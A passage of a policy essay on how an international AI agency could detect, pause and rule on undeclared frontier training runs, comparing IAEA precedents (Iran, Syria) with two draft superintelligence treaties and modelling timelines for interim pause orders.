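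Even with better records, most of the remaining delay would be spent waiting for the board. If the board took as long as the IAEA's board did over Iran once it had the evidence, better records would bring the finding forward from day 734 to day 694, which is still almost 600 days after the training run ended.

When Scher and Thiergart wrote, they also judged that the vast majority of the methods still needed years of research. They thought one of the more promising, a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside each AI chip and records that chip's activity, could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Until then, they argue, inspectors with physical access to data centres can often do the same job. But physical inspections take longer and require the government's consent, and a government can gain a lot of time by refusing, as Syria did.

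### Less computing power, spread over more places

Developers can increasingly get the same capability from less computation, which works against an agency that looks for large runs in large buildings. OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Epoch did not expect OpenAI to repeat this with GPT-6, so the largest runs may keep growing even as older capabilities take less computation to reproduce.

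Developers can also divide a run among several sites. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Both companies did it openly, to get more computing power than one site could provide. A government could do it to avoid detection. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. An agency might then have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

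An agency would have longer to detect a frontier developer than the final training run lasts, because the developer's earlier research also leaves traces. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to the final runs of released models, and much of the rest to experiments. A follower who already knows what works can skip most of these experiments, and so would leave traces for less time.

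Delays in reaching a finding do more harm when algorithms are becoming more efficient, a problem with no close nuclear parallel. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the computation needed for a given capability falls almost eightfold in 684 days. If a board took that long to rule on a 100-day training run, the same chips could by then produce an equally capable model in about 13 days.

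## How an AI agency could act before a breach is formally found

In the hypothetical example of a 100-day training run, a board that meets quarterly would find the breach on day 95 on average, leaving five days to stop the run. An agency would have far more time if someone could issue an interim order, which pauses an activity before the board decides whether a breach occurred.

The IAEA's closest equivalent to acting before a formal finding is the demand for "essential and urgent" action. Only the Board can make that demand, so the IAEA has to wait for the same governors who decide whether a state is in noncompliance.

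### Two draft treaties

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters call it an illustration and note that they are not policymakers.

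The ISIA draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of a computation. Training GPT-4 took more than ten times that. Governments would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and smaller runs would need no permission. An Executive Council of 15 states would oversee the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on it but no veto.

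A companion text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), keeps most of the ISIA draft's rules but gives the power to a council that starts with only the United States and China. Both must agree to any decision, and either can veto what the technical staff decide. The four researchers who wrote it work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They argue that no agreement can work without these two countries because they lead in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

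| | IAEA | ISIA draft | US–Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a breach | Board of 35 states | Council of 15 states | Council of the United States and China |
| Votes needed | Simple majority | Simple majority | Both members |
| Access to a suspected site | No deadline; needs the state's agreement | Within 24 hours of the agency's call | Within 24 hours of the council's call |
| State's answer to an accusation | "Every reasonable opportunity" | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | The same |
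| Deadline for the finding | None | None | None |

Both drafts set deadlines for the accused state but none for the council that judges it. If the state's explanation does not settle the matter, the council may ask for more documents and hold closed technical sessions with no time limit. The IAEA's Board similarly spent much of its time on Iran asking for further reports.

The ISIA draft contains one rule that could speed up a vote. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it must decide by majority. But the rule is in the provisions on technical definitions and covers accepting "changes", so it is unclear whether it would apply to a finding.

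The drafters thought carefully about the other deadlines. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. The commentary *Article XI Dispute Resolution* explains that the drafters halved this because of the speed of digital technology, and that five days may still be too long. Scher and colleagues also write that they measured the timeline in "hours and days" in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before acting themselves, and the missing deadline matters most for that purpose.

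### Proposals closer to the IAEA

Other writers on an "IAEA for AI" have mostly examined the IAEA's inspections and its lack of enforcement power. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) values the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, the OPCW, for verification, but notes that both leave enforcement to governments and the Security Council. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria. Wasil also describes the first Iranian case but does not mention how long the Board took to decide it.

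Wasil draws partly on *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which examines nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls. Its lessons for AI cover verification, enforcement and the balance of power between nations. Wasil does not propose a deadline for finding a breach.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage compares nuclear and AI "breakout times". A nuclear breakout time is how long a state needs to get a weapon once it has decided to build one, and the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran's at about a year. Brundage thinks some important changes in AI could conceivably take hours or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might take months. He suggests that AI systems could help with auditing. That might shorten the time needed to gather evidence, but governments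 would still have to decide what the evidence meant.

Krawec takes no position on whether an AI agency should exist. She notes that the IAEA reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year, and three consecutive 100-day training runs could fit between two conclusions. An agency that copied the IAEA's inspections and its Board would have no time limit for deciding whether a state was in noncompliance.

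### Advance approval

Inspectors in Syria spent years establishing what a building had been for. An AI agency could avoid some of that work if every large training run needed approval in advance. Inspectors would then only have to show that a run was taking place without approval, not what the developer intended. Under the ISIA draft, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

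Inspectors would still have to show that the chips were training a model rather than answering customers' questions. Both drafts therefore also control the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. An undeclared cluster would be a breach whatever it was computing. In the ISIA draft, if the agency cannot verify what declared chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. By contrast, when the IAEA cannot verify a state's declarations, its Board "may" report the state, and the plant can keep running.

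Governments would also have to send the agency an updated register of their chip clusters at least every 90 days. These updates alone would be far too slow, because a forbidden run that started the day after one was due could be 89 days old by the time the next was due.

Approval can delay honest developers too. In the ISIA draft, 30 days of silence from the agency counts as consent, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes, and a government can appeal only to the Director-General or the council. The US–Chinese draft requires inspectors from both countries to approve each run in writing at the site, so a run can't go ahead if either side stays silent. Either country's inspectors could hold up the other's runs for commercial reasons. Fear of retaliation might deter them, or retaliation might block every run. The damage would be limited, since the draft already bans the largest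 runs.

The low threshold makes it especially important to control chips in advance. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would take about 28 hours, and an inspector is unlikely to notice, report and stop a run that quickly. In a large data centre, the agency could keep a run below the threshold only if it already controlled the chips. A later order could only reduce how far the run went past it.

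### Pause orders

An agency that can order a pause as soon as it has good grounds for suspicion does not have to wait for a full report and a board meeting. Both drafts let the technical staff do this without a prior vote. If monitoring turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", they can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until they think it is safe to continue.

This power to pause runs appears among the rules for runs that a government has declared. For a run above the legal limit, Article IV of the ISIA draft requires the government that discovers it to report and halt it. A government that was secretly training the model would therefore have to report itself. An agency meant to catch such a government would also need an explicit power to pause undeclared runs.

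The ISIA draft also sets no time limit on a pause. A government can appeal against slow approvals but not against a pause order. Yet the Director-General's emergency changes to the thresholds lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. A similar rule with a shorter period would suit pause orders.

In the US–Chinese draft, either country can veto the technical staff's decisions, presumably including an order to pause its own run. The other country would still learn of the order, but governments with a seat on the council could choose whether to obey it, and only those without a seat would be bound by it.

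A broad order to restrict an AI model can affect more people than it targets. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do comparable things. After Anthropic trained a filter against the method, access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

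Customers lost access to the models for up to 19 days, for reasons that Anthropic still disputed. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. Few laws do this. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains when it may start again.

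Pausing a training run does less damage than withdrawing a product, because the developer can resume from a saved copy. A two-week pause on 25,000 chips wastes 8.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly the price implied by Olmo 3's training costs, that is about $17 million. The developer might lose more by falling behind a competitor. The agency could reduce the harm by compensating developers for mistaken orders and by letting each order lapse unless the board renews it.

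Because a pause is temporary, it needs less proof than a finding. Let p be the probability that the run is forbidden, L the harm if a forbidden run finishes, and C the cost of pausing a lawful one. If a pause would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

If a breach would do 20 times as much harm as a pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a breach is above about 5 per cent. That is far below "very likely", which some governors considered too weak in Syria's case. But an agency that acted on a 5 per cent suspicion would be wrong most of the time, and governments might soon stop obeying it, so in practice it would need a higher standard.

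Governments would put heavy pressure on whoever held this power. In 2003 the United States pressed the IAEA's Secretariat over a single word, "non-compliance", and an order to halt a large training run would matter far more to the state concerned. A Director-General might respond by never issuing such an order, much as the IAEA never demanded a special inspection in Syria.

The treaty could give the Director-General less discretion by listing events that require an order, such as the discovery of an undeclared cluster or a refusal to admit inspectors. A government that objected to such an order would be objecting to a rule it had accepted by signing the treaty. The ISIA draft also makes the Director-General fairly hard to remove, since a recall takes a two-thirds majority of the council. These protections would help most in clear cases, and less when someone has to decide whether a model's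 behaviour is "worrisome".

### Refusal of access

Syria gained 916 days by refusing access after the Secretariat's first report. Both drafts would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors after the agency or its council calls for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for challenge inspections at 12 hours' notice, according to Wasil, so governments can agree to such deadlines.

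But the council must approve each inspection before the 24 hours begin. The ISIA draft requires a majority, while the US–Chinese draft requires both members to agree, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Both drafts require the agency to keep lists of approved inspectors, but neither specifies what happens if the state rejects everyone on them.

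Neither draft specifies what happens if a state still refuses access when the 24 hours are up. A treaty could count the refusal as a breach after one or three days and require the secretariat to order a pause. The board would then only have to establish that the state had refused, as in North Korea's case.

A state may have honest reasons to keep inspectors out. A data centre can hold military secrets, and Iran's bombed sites may have been dangerous to enter. An AI agency could allow more time on condition that the chips stayed off. It might check this from outside by measuring the building's power use and heat, although satellite estimates are too rough to reveal a small group of chips still running. The operator would then lose computing time by stalling, unlike Syria, which lost nothing when it stalled the IAEA.

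### Voting deadlines and default findings

A deadline for the board's vote would shorten the decision stage only if the treaty specified what happens if the board misses it. If a missed deadline meant no finding, a majority that wanted to protect a state could let it pass. Action has to be the default, as it was when snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran.

An AI agency could treat findings the same way. A finding by the secretariat would stand unless a majority of the board overturned it within, for example, 14 days. Governors could not delay it by staying silent or asking for another report.

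This might not have produced a finding against Iran in November 2003. The three European governments, Russia, China and the non-aligned states could perhaps have formed a majority to overturn one. But they would have had to vote publicly that Iran had not broken its agreement, weeks after Iran admitted to secret enrichment. The Europeans might have found that harder than not proposing a finding.

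The rule could also move the delay to an earlier stage. If every report automatically became a finding, a cautious Director-General might hold reports back, as ElBaradei reportedly did with cases he thought unclear. Many governments would also reasonably object to international officials making a finding by default, since a finding can lead to sanctions or help justify an attack. A default that applied only to the pause would be easier to defend. The pause order would stay in force until the board voted to lift it, and the finding could have a later deadline and a higher standard of proof.

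When a council has only two members, the outcome depends mostly on what happens if they disagree. The US–Chinese draft requires both members to agree that there was a violation, so a country accused by the other can always prevent a finding. If the staff's finding stood unless both members agreed to overturn it, the accused country could not block it alone, but it would probably never have signed a treaty with that rule.

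### Consequences agreed in advance

Even a prompt finding comes too late if governments then negotiate for months about what to do. Goldschmidt's standing Security Council resolution was meant to prevent this delay in nuclear cases. For AI, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests penalties that include revoking licences to use computing power, trade restrictions, and chips that switch themselves off when they pass a limit on FLOP. If a chip needed a new licence every few weeks, the agency could stop it by not renewing the licence, without sending anyone to the site.

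Chips with built-in controls that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat in secret are not ready. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought developing these controls would take another two to five years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that most plans for a halt depend on technology at an early stage of development.

Both drafts allow action without a finding in the most serious cases. Under Article XII of the ISIA draft, any member state with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

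Letting members attack without a formal finding removes the decision stage altogether, but it has serious drawbacks. Each government would judge its own evidence, as the United States did before it invaded Iraq in 2003. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might not keep that promise. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. After those strikes, the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

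Scher and colleagues reply that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules make such attacks easier to predict and harder to abuse. They also stress that force should be a last resort. This is a good reason for a fast council, because a government that expects a ruling within days has less reason to attack before the council rules.

### The same 100-day run under two designs

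The table compares how a copy of the IAEA and an agency that can issue interim orders would handle the same undeclared run. In both cases, inspectors notice the run on day 20, the full report is ready on day 50, and switching off the chips takes ten days after an order or a finding. The copy of the IAEA waits the average 45 days for its next board meeting. The other agency has a 24-hour deadline for access, and its board has 14 days to overturn an order or a finding. All of these periods are assumptions.

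| Day | Copy of the IAEA | Agency with interim orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts | The run starts |
| 20 | Inspectors notice it and question the government | Inspectors notice it and demand access within 24 hours |
| 21 | Talks continue | The government refuses, and the secretariat orders a pause |
| 26 | Talks continue | The government's five days to explain itself end |
| 31 | Inspectors are still writing their report | The chips are off |
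| 35 | Inspectors are still writing their report | The board's time to overturn the pause ends |
| 50 | The secretariat sends its report to the board | The secretariat issues its report and finding |
| 64 | The board has not yet met | The finding becomes final unless the board has overturned it |
| 95 | The board finds a breach | – |
| 100 | The run finishes | – |
| 105 | The chips would have gone off | – |

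The interim order stops the run when 31 per cent of the training is done, whereas an agency modelled on the IAEA would act five days too late to stop it. Even if that agency's board decided in 12 days, as the IAEA's board did over Iran in 2025, the chips would stay on until day 72, mainly because the board would still have to wait for the full report.

Interim orders also give inspectors more time to notice the run. With the same ten days for enforcement, this agency can stop it if inspectors notice it before day 89, whereas the copy of the IAEA, with its average wait, needs them to notice it before day 15.

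Suppose instead that the chips were doing lawful work and the government had refused access to protect a military secret. If the operator obeyed the pause order at once, the government explained its refusal on day 26, and the secretariat lifted the pause on day 27, the operator would lose six days of computing. Under the agency that copied the IAEA, the operator would probably lose nothing, because the two sides would settle the matter before the report was due.

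If the government ignores the agency, the run finishes on day 100 under both designs. But other governments would get a formal warning on day 21 instead of day 95, giving them 74 more days to pressure that government or prepare for the finished model.

Even when the interim order works, it comes late by the drafts' standard. A run on 10,000 H100 chips would have passed 10^24 FLOP on its second day and used more than 26 times that by day 31. Interim orders suit a treaty that bans only runs of several months much better.

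### Whether governments would agree

Governments have seldom given an international body as much power over them as the ISIA draft would. A majority of 15 states could find the United States or China in breach, and the agency's staff could pause their training runs. Even the treaty banning nuclear tests doesn't let its organisation's council or conference of members impose a solution to a dispute, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*. The US–Chinese draft is easier for both countries to accept because each can block action against itself, but that also makes it weakest against the two countries with the most advanced AI.

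Scher and colleagues expect each country to keep watching the other despite the veto, using its own inspections and intelligence services. Either could also take Protective Actions against the other, so the agreement would depend on each side's fear of the other's response. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten China with trade restrictions.

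By November 2026 the United States and China were developing a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, but neither measure would let anyone stop a training run.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) concedes that governments lack the will to adopt its agreement now. It argues that the same is true of many policies until a crisis or a change in public opinion, and it proposes smaller steps first, such as governments notifying each other of major training runs. Even if a crisis persuaded governments to limit AI, they could still insist on a veto, as the permanent members of the Security Council did after the Second World War.

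### Delays that no rule removes

Every deadline in these designs starts when someone notices a run, and the agency may not notice one for years if a government hides the data centre well. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty that had no inspections, and kept the programme secret until defectors exposed it. Both AI drafts offer whistleblowers asylum, which could encourage people to come forward sooner, but a treaty cannot control when they do.

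Enforcement also takes time because, unless the chips can lock themselves, someone has to reach the building, get inside and cut the power. A government that controls the building can prevent this for as long as it is willing to bear the consequences. A treaty can make those consequences start sooner, but whether the United States or China faced them would still depend on other governments' willingness to impose them.

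The agency would need time before it could inspect anything. Both drafts give governments 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find their chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. A government could start and finish a 100-day training run in that time.
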